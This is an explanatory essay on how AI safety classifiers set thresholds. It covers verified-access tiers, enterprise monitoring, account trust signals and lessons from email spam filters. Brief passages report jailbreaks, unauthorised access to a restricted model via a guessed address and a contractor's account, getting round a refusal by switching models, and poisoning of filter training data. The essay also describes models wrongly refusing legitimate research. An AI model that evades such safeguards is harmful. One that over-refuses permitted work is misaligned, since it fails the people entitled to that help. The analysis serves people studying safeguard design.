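On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that gives business customers a different part of the job. They keep the stored conversations and handle human review, and they can also hold the encryption keys. Many banks, law firms and healthcare companies had found Fable 5's 30-day data retention hard to accept.

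The monitoring looks for misuse that appears only across many requests, such as an attack split into harmless-looking steps or the use of stolen credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the version that entered public beta in November. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners can't read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

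None of this gives customers control of a threshold. Anthropic states that the options don't change the model's behaviour, and a Wells Fargo executive said the bank keeps the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the customer is now responsible for staffing the alert queue. If the monitoring is too strict, the customer's security team spends its time on false alarms.

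The arrangement also separates the people who learn about errors from the people who can correct them. A bank's reviewers find out which alerts were false, but Anthropic controls the monitoring. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use the customer's data to train its classifiers, so it may not learn that the monitoring is too sensitive unless customers report false alarms. Missed attacks are even harder to report because neither side receives an alert.

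Customer review works best when the customer is the likely victim, as when someone steals its credentials. It is weaker when the business itself is doing something dangerous, because the people who receive the alert may be responsible or may work for those who are.

OpenAI's similar system leaves more of the decision to the developer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI will receive the category and severity of each alert, but not the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to take action against the customer. Customers can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations. Sending the alerts to OpenAI makes it harder for a customer to cover up misuse, but a business could face enforcement based on a category and severity rating that OpenAI can't check against the conversation unless the business shares it.

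### The Pentagon as a customer

In early 2026, AI companies and the US Department of War disagreed mainly about which military uses of the companies' models to permit, but also about who should control the safety classifiers. According to a Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026), the department had pushed companies to offer their tools on classified networks without the usual restrictions on users.

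OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but did not agree to supply versions without guardrails. It runs the safeguards itself and can update the classifiers. Google also agreed to all lawful use. It promised to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Anthropic refused the department's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

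Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly called Google's agreement "shameful", partly because of the promise to modify the filters. Supporters of the promise could reply that military planners have to discuss weapons and violence as part of their job, and that a classifier tuned for the public would often interfere with their work. The department also knows far more than Google about who is using the model and why.

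But the people most exposed to a mistake may be civilians in another country, who have no say in the contract and may never learn that a filter was loosened. The department's size also gives it more leverage than an ordinary Gemini customer, who chooses from the settings Google offers. A government can negotiate for other changes and penalise a company that declines. OpenAI's agreement at least lets someone outside the department keep a classifier running.

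### How well can operators choose?

The case for operator control is strongest where the operator understands its users and those users bear most of the harm when the filter is too strict or too lenient. Google gives the example of a video game, whose developers may reasonably accept more "dangerous" dialogue than other businesses would. Players complain to the developers when the filter breaks scenes or lets abuse through, and the developers can adjust the setting without waiting for Google to understand their game.

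Most operators, however, lack good test data. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, someone has to read about 100,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. If the filter catches 90 of those, its true recall could plausibly be from about 82% to 95%. A small clinic or games studio is unlikely to read that many messages even once, let alone after every update.

Providers' own figures don't give operators enough information to choose a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Scores range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, so errors are likely to differ greatly between categories. The sheet doesn't recommend thresholds or give error rates at specific thresholds, and its tests date from September 2024.

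Published research can be just as hard to apply. Wang and Li report an F1 score of 45.2% for Llama Guard 3 on answers from the SafeRLHF benchmark, while Ding and colleagues report 89.5% on a benchmark of the same name. They presumably used different samples or labels. If an operator read only one of these papers, its idea of how much the classifier misses would depend heavily on which one it read.

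Commercial pressure usually favours looser filters, but not always. A bank gains little from a chatbot that discusses violence, and one offensive answer could embarrass it, so it may choose a stricter setting than its customers would like. The strict setting mostly harms the bank and its customers, who can go elsewhere, whereas a lenient setting for weapons or hacking can harm outsiders and attract attackers.

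Providers restrict customers' control over some protections against harm to outsiders. Google fixes its protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and OpenAI offers its classifier for child-abuse images only to approved organisations. But customers can adjust some jailbreak filters, even though a successful jailbreak can also expose outsiders to harm. Letting customers switch these filters off is safe only if the fixed protections still work when the model has been jailbroken.

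There seems to be no published evidence on how operators set these controls. The providers must have the data, because their systems apply the settings to every request. They could publish how many customers use each setting without naming anybody, which would help show whether operators tend to loosen their filters, tighten them or leave them unchanged.

If most customers never change the default threshold, which seems likely for small businesses, it is in practice a fixed threshold set by the provider. Microsoft's customers would mostly block medium-severity content, while Google's would mostly have no extra filter. This difference would have little to do with what either group knows about its users.

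## Should the threshold depend on who is asking?

An operator's setting usually applies to everyone who uses its product. A developer can instead vary the threshold based on what it knows about the person or organisation sending the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the main reason. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to break into it, and a classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish between the two.

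### One cost rule, two thresholds

Suppose a developer receives questions about exploiting software flaws from the general public and from verified defenders. In this invented example, one in 100 of the public's questions is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of the defenders' questions. For both groups, answering a malicious question is 500 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, so the developer minimizes expected harm by blocking any question with more than about a 0.2% chance of being malicious.

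The developer calibrated its classifier on a test set that was half malicious. One question scores 0.8, which means that questions like it are four times as common among malicious questions as among harmless ones. Adjusting for the base rate gives very different results for the two groups:

| | General public | Verified defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that this question is malicious | about 4% | about 0.04% |
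| Harmless questions blocked per malicious one, at this score | about 25 | about 2,500 |
| Decision | Block | Answer |
| Threshold on the classifier's score | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The developer values the two errors identically for everyone, but it should still use a much more lenient threshold for the defenders.

The harm from each kind of error may also depend on who is asking. A wrongful refusal probably hurts a defender more than a curious member of the public, which favours an even more lenient threshold for defenders. But a malicious insider at a power company could do more damage than a stranger. If a miss among verified defenders were 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, their threshold would fall to 0.67 and the system should block the question after all.

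The developer also needs evidence from outside the conversation to identify defenders, since any user can claim to be one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at screening users.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced a single level of access for security professionals with three tiers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that members of that project, the first outside organisations to get Mythos Preview, move to the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

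| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
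| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and confirm basic account security. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do in the tier below.

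Some limits apply to everyone. For example, no tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work also doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

Anthropic describes all this as adjusting its safeguards. A month before the new tiers, it told one applicant by email that it had adjusted the safeguards on the applicant's accounts to allow the uses described (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). That could mean a higher threshold, a narrower policy or both. The tiers look more like policy changes, since each permits new kinds of work. The base-rate argument can still justify them, because a category of requests may be too risky to answer for strangers but safe enough for vetted teams.

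Biologists waited longer for their own programme. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model was still blocking life-science research while the company prepared an access scheme. R&D World reported that Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and initially opened it to invited US organisations. Researchers can now apply, and Anthropic says the programme gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development.

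Those models include Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two on a test of scientific research, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. Verified users would gain less than a percentage point on that test, though a virologist would presumably notice a much larger difference.

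### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme for security work is now called Daybreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the company divided it into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers offensive work.

Blue status loosens the safeguards on only some models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but keeps the standard safeguards on the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer has Red status. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue status faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone OpenAI has never checked.

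In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, the looser setting is off by default even for approved users, who switch it on before they make a request. This keeps a security team's everyday work under the standard safeguards, where a mistake by the team or its software can do less harm.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers more detailed answers on dual-use biology topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, but still blocks help with weapons. It is open only to select institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before approving them.

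### Who controls the status

The developer sets every tier, and customers' status determines which one they get. Customers can apply for looser safeguards, but they can't change the tiers' boundaries. Administrators at an approved company have some control because they decide which staff or projects get the looser safeguards. On Anthropic's Team plan, they don't have this choice because access covers every user.

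Operators can't freely pass their status on to customers. By default, Anthropic's cyber programme covers only security work on the applicant's own products and systems. A firm needs separate approval for its staff to use Claude on work for clients, and the clients may receive only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet for products whose users can prompt it. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and refers businesses that offer them to a partner programme.

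These restrictions follow from the base-rate argument. A security firm's staff may be almost entirely honest, but that is little evidence that the people who sign up for its chatbot are. Anthropic does let approved users link their own accounts to some third-party tools built on Claude. The tool's operator has to support the programme, but the looser safeguards depend on whether the user has been approved, not on whether the operator has.

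### Judging people who never applied

Developers can also sort accounts without asking users to apply. Anthropic is trying to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't name. OpenAI also uses status to make safeguards stricter. For example, its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's second refusal boundary as covering a broader range of dual-use risks.

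An account's history can be good evidence about its owner, but it can also include the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer trusts an account less, and sets a stricter threshold for it, each time the classifier flags a request. A toxicologist whose harmless questions often trigger flags would get a stricter threshold, which would produce more flags and reduce the developer's trust further. The developer could avoid this by counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

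Age prediction applies the same idea to whole populations. A developer can estimate from account activity whether someone is under 18 and choose a safety setting accordingly. Suppose a product has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age classifier correctly classifies 90% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors. The stricter setting then covers 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, while 10,000 minors get the adult setting.

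Each mistake about a person's age affects all of that person's requests. Suppose a system misclassifies 5% of adults as minors. If the adult setting wrongly refuses 0.1% of the requests that are harmless for an adult, and the setting for minors refuses 5% of them, adults as a whole have about 0.35% of their harmless requests refused. The misclassified adults receive nearly three-quarters of those refusals. Making the adult setting more lenient wouldn't help them, because the system applies the setting for minors to their requests. A content filter that looked accurate in testing could therefore still frustrate tens of thousands of adults.

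The age classifier has its own threshold, and the base rate matters there too. If only 1% of the users were minors, the same classifier would give the stricter setting to 9,000 minors and 49,500 adults. A developer could let adults correct the mistake by proving their age, but those adults would have to give up some privacy because of the classifier's error.

### Delay, paperwork and privacy

Verification is a much smaller burden for a bank with a compliance department than for a lone developer with a bug to fix. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how its author asked Claude to look for security problems in a product he runs. Claude found one with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days for approval, handing over his ID and losing any exemption from data retention. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model with freely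 downloadable weights.

Some of these objections can be answered. Anthropic now aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, and organisations already exempt from data retention on Fable or Mythos can keep the exemption for internal work. Patching known flaws isn't supposed to require verification, so part of the author's trouble was probably an ordinary false positive. But even a two-day wait is little help to someone wrongly refused in the middle of a task.

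He also argues that criminals can use models without safeguards. If those models are nearly as capable as Anthropic's, its strict default prevents little harm, and under the cost rule the threshold should be more lenient for everyone, verified or not. The case for verification is strongest for abilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Anthropic may ask an individual for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and by default it stores program members' data so that it can look for misuse. Letting eligible organisations hold their own monitoring data should eventually ease the storage problem, but it won't help a researcher who needs to stay anonymous, perhaps because their government punishes people who expose its spyware.

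### Who gets left out

Both companies offer independent researchers only the lower tiers of access, however good their record. A testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can cite credit for finding a vulnerability as evidence, but an individual with the same credit can't apply. Firms can also provide background checks and controlled devices, which are reasonable grounds for more trust. Still, the base-rate argument is about evidence, and some individuals could presumably provide enough.

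Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the factors that may exclude an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

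Even an honest applicant may be forced to share its access. But a hospital in an excluded country needs to secure its systems as much as one in the United States, and attackers can target it without Anthropic's approval. A developer could reduce the harm of exclusion by offering such hospitals finished patches or a supervised testing service, without giving them the less restricted model.

Verification can also make the default stricter for unverified users. In the example with two groups, suppose that half of the public's harmless questions move to verified accounts and the malicious ones stay. The share of malicious questions among those that remain doubles to about 2%, and the cost rule lowers the public's threshold from 0.17 to 0.09. Honest people who can't or won't apply for verification would then be wrongly refused more often.

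### Stolen access

A criminal who takes over a verified account gets its looser safeguards. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached the restricted Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

Even a little account theft can undo the benefit of verification. If one in every 1,000 requests from the verified defenders' accounts is a malicious request sent by a thief, the group's base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. The right threshold then falls from 0.95 to about 0.64, so the system should block the question that scored 0.8, even though nearly everyone who asks it is still honest.

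This is why much of the paperwork concerns account security. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks for its higher tiers. The cap on users limits how many accounts can be stolen, and a company that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key. These measures make theft harder, but they add to the burden on small teams and do little about an approved employee who turns malicious.

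### Decisions that users can't contest

Someone who applies for verified access at least learns the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI may offer another attempt at identity verification, but its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue accounts, and those users had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

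An account trust score is hard to challenge because users may not know that it has affected them. Developers have a reason to keep the signals behind the score secret, since attackers who knew them could imitate a trusted account. But developers could still tell users that their account is on a stricter setting and let them ask a person to review the decision, without revealing the signals. Some attackers would respond by opening new accounts, so developers would have to avoid giving a new account more trust than one they had just downgraded.

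## What did email providers learn from adaptive spam filters?

Email providers had to judge strangers by their messages and their record long before AI developers did. They tried very high thresholds, thresholds that administrators and users could change, and filters that learned from users' reports. For email, a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox.

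### From near-certainty to a score of five

In the 1990s, people filtered junk mail mostly with hand-written rules, which they had to keep revising as the junk changed. In 1998, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, proposed a filter that learned from mail the user had already sorted. It estimated the probability that a new message was junk from its words and from clues such as the time it arrived (most junk came at night). Losing a real message is much worse than having to delete a junk one, so the filter blocked a message only if this probability was above 99.9%.

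In a test on one user's mail for a week, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. With a threshold of 99.9%, no more than about one in 1,000 blocked messages should have been legitimate if the filter's probabilities were accurate, but 3 of 39 were. Sahami and colleagues already doubted the probabilities, because the method treats every word as independent evidence, but they still considered the threshold reasonable. They also thought the user had lost nothing important, because one of the three messages was junk that someone had forwarded and the other two were news stories of little interest to the user.

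Two years later, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, put a number on the cost of a lost message. They counted one blocked legitimate message as equal to λ delivered spam messages, for which the cost rule gives a threshold of λ / (1 + λ). The right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. If the filter deletes it, they suggested 999. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to use a private address instead, λ could be 9, or even 1 if the recipient doesn't mind making work for the sender. They tested all three on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages:

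| λ | Threshold | What happens to blocked mail | Spam caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Returned, ignoring the sender's extra work | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 0.9 | Returned, counting the sender's extra work | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| 999 | 0.999 | Deleted | 63.1% | 100% |

The last row makes the filter look safer than it is. The collection had only 481 spam messages, so at λ = 999, blocking one legitimate message counts as worse than letting all the spam through. Some versions of the filter blocked about two, which made them over four times as bad as having no filter. The best version avoided this at only one of the 14 vocabulary sizes tested. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter wasn't safe enough to delete mail, but was clearly worth having with a safety net.

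The 1998 test gives a similar result. With λ at 999, that week's three false positives and nine misses count as much as 3,006 missed spam messages, far worse than the 45 that would have got through with no filter. With λ at 9, the same errors count as 36, so the filter is slightly better than none even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described a similar filter that learned from messages users had marked as spam or legitimate. He used a threshold of 0.9 but thought the exact figure hardly mattered because few messages scored in the middle of the range. Graham reported that the filter missed only 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked nothing legitimate, according to a blog post about the essay, also titled *A plan for spam* (Willison, 2002).

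SpamAssassin, a free filter that organisations can run on their mail servers, adds up points for the rules a message matches instead of estimating a probability. It treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. Administrators can change the threshold for a whole site, and users can set their own in a preferences file. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to use 8.0 or 10.0. The more lenient setting makes sense for a provider because it filters mail for thousands of people who didn't choose the threshold and may not know they can change it.

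### How a filter adapts

Suppose a furniture shop starts sending a newsletter to all its past customers. The filter gives the first issue a low spam score, so it reaches the inbox, where some recipients report it as spam. The provider uses these reports as free labels to retrain its filter. The next issue has similar wording and links, so it gets a higher score. If the filter also learns from each person's own choices, the newsletter may go to junk for someone who reported it and to the inbox for someone who didn't.

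The provider also keeps a record of the shop. Google's *Email sender guidelines* tell senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines this rate as the share of messages that recipients manually mark as spam, so a sender should get fewer than 30 reports per 10,000 messages. Outside companies also compile reputation ratings, partly from spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses to sign up for anything. Mail sent to one suggests that the sender didn't ask permission.

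Through all of this, the threshold can stay where it was. The newsletter's score rises instead, and the shop can't tell the difference.

The junk folder is the safety net that Androutsopoulos and colleagues were looking for, and it is less trouble than returning mail to the sender. A user who finds a legitimate message there can move it back, which also gives the filter a correction. This makes a false positive much less harmful, which justifies a threshold lower than 99.9%.

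But users have to look in the junk folder to find a misfiled message. Someone waiting for a password-reset email will check it within minutes, while someone who isn't expecting a job offer from a former colleague may never check. The harm from a false positive therefore varies a great deal between messages, and it is greatest for important messages that nobody expects.

### Learning from mistakes, including the filter's own

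A filter that trains on its own classifications can make its mistakes worse. If SpamAssassin learned from every message that scored 5.0 or more, a newsletter wrongly scored at 6 would become an example of spam, and the next issue would score higher. The software therefore uses separate cut-offs for automatic learning. By default, it learns a message as spam only at 12.0 or more and as legitimate only below 0.1, and it leaves out the points from its own trained component when it calculates these scores. This reduces the risk, but the filter can still learn a legitimate message as spam if several rules wrongly give it a very high score.

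User corrections should catch such cases, but people rarely see the legitimate messages in their junk folder, whereas they see spam in their inbox and can report it at once. A filter that assumes uncorrected messages were classified correctly will therefore learn more about the spam it misses than about its false positives. The complaint rate has a similar gap, since nobody can report a message as spam if the filter has already put it in junk.

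Adaptive filters didn't end the manual work either. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning had degenerated into a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter authors, which its supporters had expected it to prevent. He proposed that filters also learn how to split a message into pieces for analysis.

Attackers can also corrupt the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied SpamBayes, a popular filter that uses two thresholds to sort mail into legitimate, unsure and spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A spammer might want this because a user who keeps losing real messages will probably turn the filter off. A focused attack could hide a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.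 It changed the classification of 60% of the target messages even when the attacker knew only part of their content.

The researchers tried two defences. One measures how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and refuses to learn from those that would lower it too much. In a small experiment, it rejected every message from the broad attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because the damage doesn't show until the target message arrives.

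The other defence was a dynamic threshold. Corrupted training data raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the filter may still rank spam above legitimate mail even when the old thresholds no longer work. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the available mail and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classed legitimate mail as spam and rated only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it rated almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort most of the spam by hand. Moving the thresholds could correct for a general rise in scores, but it couldn't restore the filter's ability to tell spam from legitimate mail.

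### The dispute over political email

By 2020, a provider's spam filter could affect how much money a political campaign raised. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 new Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts and subscribed them to US candidates' mailing lists. They collected about 318,000 emails over five months. In accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent more Democratic emails to spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%), as did Yahoo, by 14.2 percentage points.

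The researchers then compared emails with similar formatting or similar topics, and Gmail's gap remained above 40 points. They inferred that a sender's political affiliation seems to play some role. But they didn't account for how many complaints each campaign had received or how it had built its mailing list, both of which affect a sender's reputation. A party whose campaigns bought more addresses, for example, could do worse even if its politics played no part in the filtering. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Outlook and Yahoo treated the other party worse.

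Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to think the companies had created the bias deliberately and suggested the filters may have learned it from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. If so, people who disliked one party's emails could have affected whether other voters saw those emails.

The study also tested whether users could correct the filters. On four Gmail accounts, the researchers moved everything out of the spam folder every five days. By the end, Gmail was sending only 5.3% of Republican emails to spam and no Democratic ones. Doing the same on Outlook and Yahoo made little difference, and reading the emails without moving them had almost no effect on any of the three. Gmail users could therefore largely undo the bias by moving emails out of spam, but few undecided voters would bother to do this regularly.

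Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, that Gmail's filtering helped Democrats. Google (2022) denied this, and the commission dismissed the complaint. Google had also asked the commission whether it could run a pilot for campaigns. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022), the pilot would judge participants' messages by recipients' direct feedback instead of the standard spam detection. It ran from September 2022 to January 2023.

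In October 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, accusing Gmail of discriminating against it before the midterm elections (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC claimed that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. It also alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, although it was sending even more email (Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*). That timing could mean that Google had intervened, but a filter that keeps retraining can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A district judge called the RNC's claims "pure speculation" and dismissed the case.

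The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026 (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). The judges described filtering as a service that Google provides to its users, and the RNC had not alleged that it was a user. They also feared that giving Google a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful spam filtering. The decision mainly established that the RNC had no legal claim on Gmail's filter. It sets no precedent, and it didn't settle whether the filter was biased.

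Political pressure continued outside the courts in August 2025, when Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that he wasn't announcing an investigation, and that Google denied any political bias. Raymond Dijkxhoorn of SURBL, which rates web domains, gave Krebs on Security (2025) the simpler explanation that the fundraising emails were landing in spam traps, which lowers any sender's reputation regardless of its politics.

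A wrong reputation rating can cause large losses because several providers may rely on it. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports that Google stopped using an outside blocklist in September 2025 after the list wrongly flagged emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform. It describes a study that found first-time donations from Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users fell by 75% while the filtering lasted. The study's estimate of $117 million in lost donations covers this period and an earlier one that affected only Outlook users. The estimate works out to over $800 for each of about 142,000 missing first-time donations, so it depends heavily on how much the researchers expected a new donor to give.

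In August 2026, Google announced a permanent version of its programme for political campaigns. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* that senders must register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks. Google can suspend a sender if recipients mark 0.3% or more of its emails as spam over 14 days. News reports described the programme as a way around the spam filter, but Google doesn't promise in its documentation to deliver messages unfiltered, as CaptainDNS points out in *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*.

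The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist, Kenneth Pennington, who called the change a "VIP lane" and believed Google was giving in to Republican pressure. Google said it wanted to provide long-term clarity for campaigns and users. Senders who had lost in court and at the FEC got a route to the inbox that ordinary businesses don't have. The court had said the filter exists to benefit Gmail users, but those users had no comparable lobby.

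The complaint limit gives those users only weak protection, because a campaign can annoy most of its recipients and stay in the programme if nearly all of them delete the emails instead of reporting them.

### How far the comparison holds

Spam filters and AI safety classifiers need very different thresholds because the more harmful error is different for each. Sahami and colleagues would tolerate hundreds of delivered spam messages to avoid losing one real email, so they set the threshold at 99.9%. Even then, a user can retrieve a blocked email from the junk folder. For a request that could help someone build a biological weapon, failing to block it is the worse error because nobody can take back the instructions after someone has read them, so the right threshold may be well below 1%.

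The comparison holds better for minor harms. If a chatbot lets through a rude joke, the damage is closer to that of a spam message, so a lenient threshold that users can adjust makes sense for much the same reasons. Falling back to a weaker model, like sending email to a junk folder, makes false positives less harmful. However, a user can recover the exact email from the junk folder, while the weaker model's answer may not be an adequate substitute.

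Spam is also much easier to learn from. It made up about a fifth of the mail in the 1998 test, so even one person's inbox supplied dozens of examples a week. Spammers usually need to reach many people to make money, and reports from the first recipients can protect the rest. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one successful conversation, and the classifier may have no earlier cases to learn from.

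The other major difference is in user feedback. Email users report the spam that reaches them but don't notice the legitimate messages that were blocked, which pushes a filter towards blocking more. AI users notice when a chatbot refuses them and may complain, but someone who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to report the mistake. A safety classifier that learned mainly from users' reports would therefore tend to become more lenient, which is more dangerous than becoming stricter when the potential harms are most serious.

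## Can a safety classifier adjust its own threshold?

When an email filter retrains on users' reports, it changes the scores it gives messages but usually not the threshold. AI researchers call a safety classifier "adaptive" if it retrains quickly in this way, if it applies a stricter setting when something looks suspicious, or if a formula moves its threshold. AI companies have documented the first two in their products. The formulas come from research papers, and the filter settings that Microsoft, Google and Amazon describe stay fixed until someone changes them. A company could still be using such a formula without having published it.

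Some papers use "adaptive" more loosely. Ding and colleagues call their classifier "strictness-adaptive" because an operator can choose a different threshold for each product, but the classifier doesn't adjust the threshold itself.

### What products do

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has retrained its safety classifier largely automatically since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Staff confirm a new threat, such as a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests in classical Chinese, and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, the harmless conversations stay on the same subject, so that the classifier learns to distinguish that help from advice against gambling. Other software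 checks the examples, retrains the classifier and tests it. A cycle takes 16 to 24 hours and requires about two hours of human effort, instead of the 40 to 90 that the manual process needed. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

Ming and colleagues found that a classifier facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err in one direction, blocking either too much or too little on the subject. Their system therefore concentrates the training data on cases that the current classifier gets wrong. This can change the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, and Elkan proved that changing this ratio can be equivalent to changing the threshold.

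Sangfor's system also has a cut-off that it recalculates after each retraining. To find harms that nobody has named yet, the software measures how much each conversation differs from the most similar ones in the training data, and picks out those above the cut-off. But this only decides what staff look at, and they don't see a group of similar conversations until it reaches 30. That may work for gambling, which many of a bank's customers might ask about, but it would miss one person asking about an unfamiliar poison.

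Settings triggered by suspicion are simpler than a threshold that moves by formula. OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts is one example, and Anthropic's use of account trust signals may be another. If there are only two settings, the developer can test both in advance and let software choose between them, whereas a formula can move the threshold to a value nobody has tested.

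### Holding flags to a budget

The simplest formula keeps the share of flagged traffic at a budget:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (share flagged − budget)

If the system flagged more than its budget yesterday, the threshold rises and the filter becomes more lenient. If it flagged less, the threshold falls. The step size, η, controls how quickly the threshold moves. The rule is easy to run because the software only has to count flags, not check which were correct.

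It fails when harmful requests become more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product receives about a million requests a day and has a budget of 1,000 flags. An attack then raises the number of harmful requests from 100 to 2,000:

| | Normal day | Attack, same threshold | Attack, after the budget rule adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 1,900 | At most 1,000 |
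| Harmless requests flagged | 905 | 905 | Whatever is left of the budget |
| Harmful requests that get through | 5 | 100 | At least 1,000 |
| Precision | 9.5% | 68% | Up to 100% |

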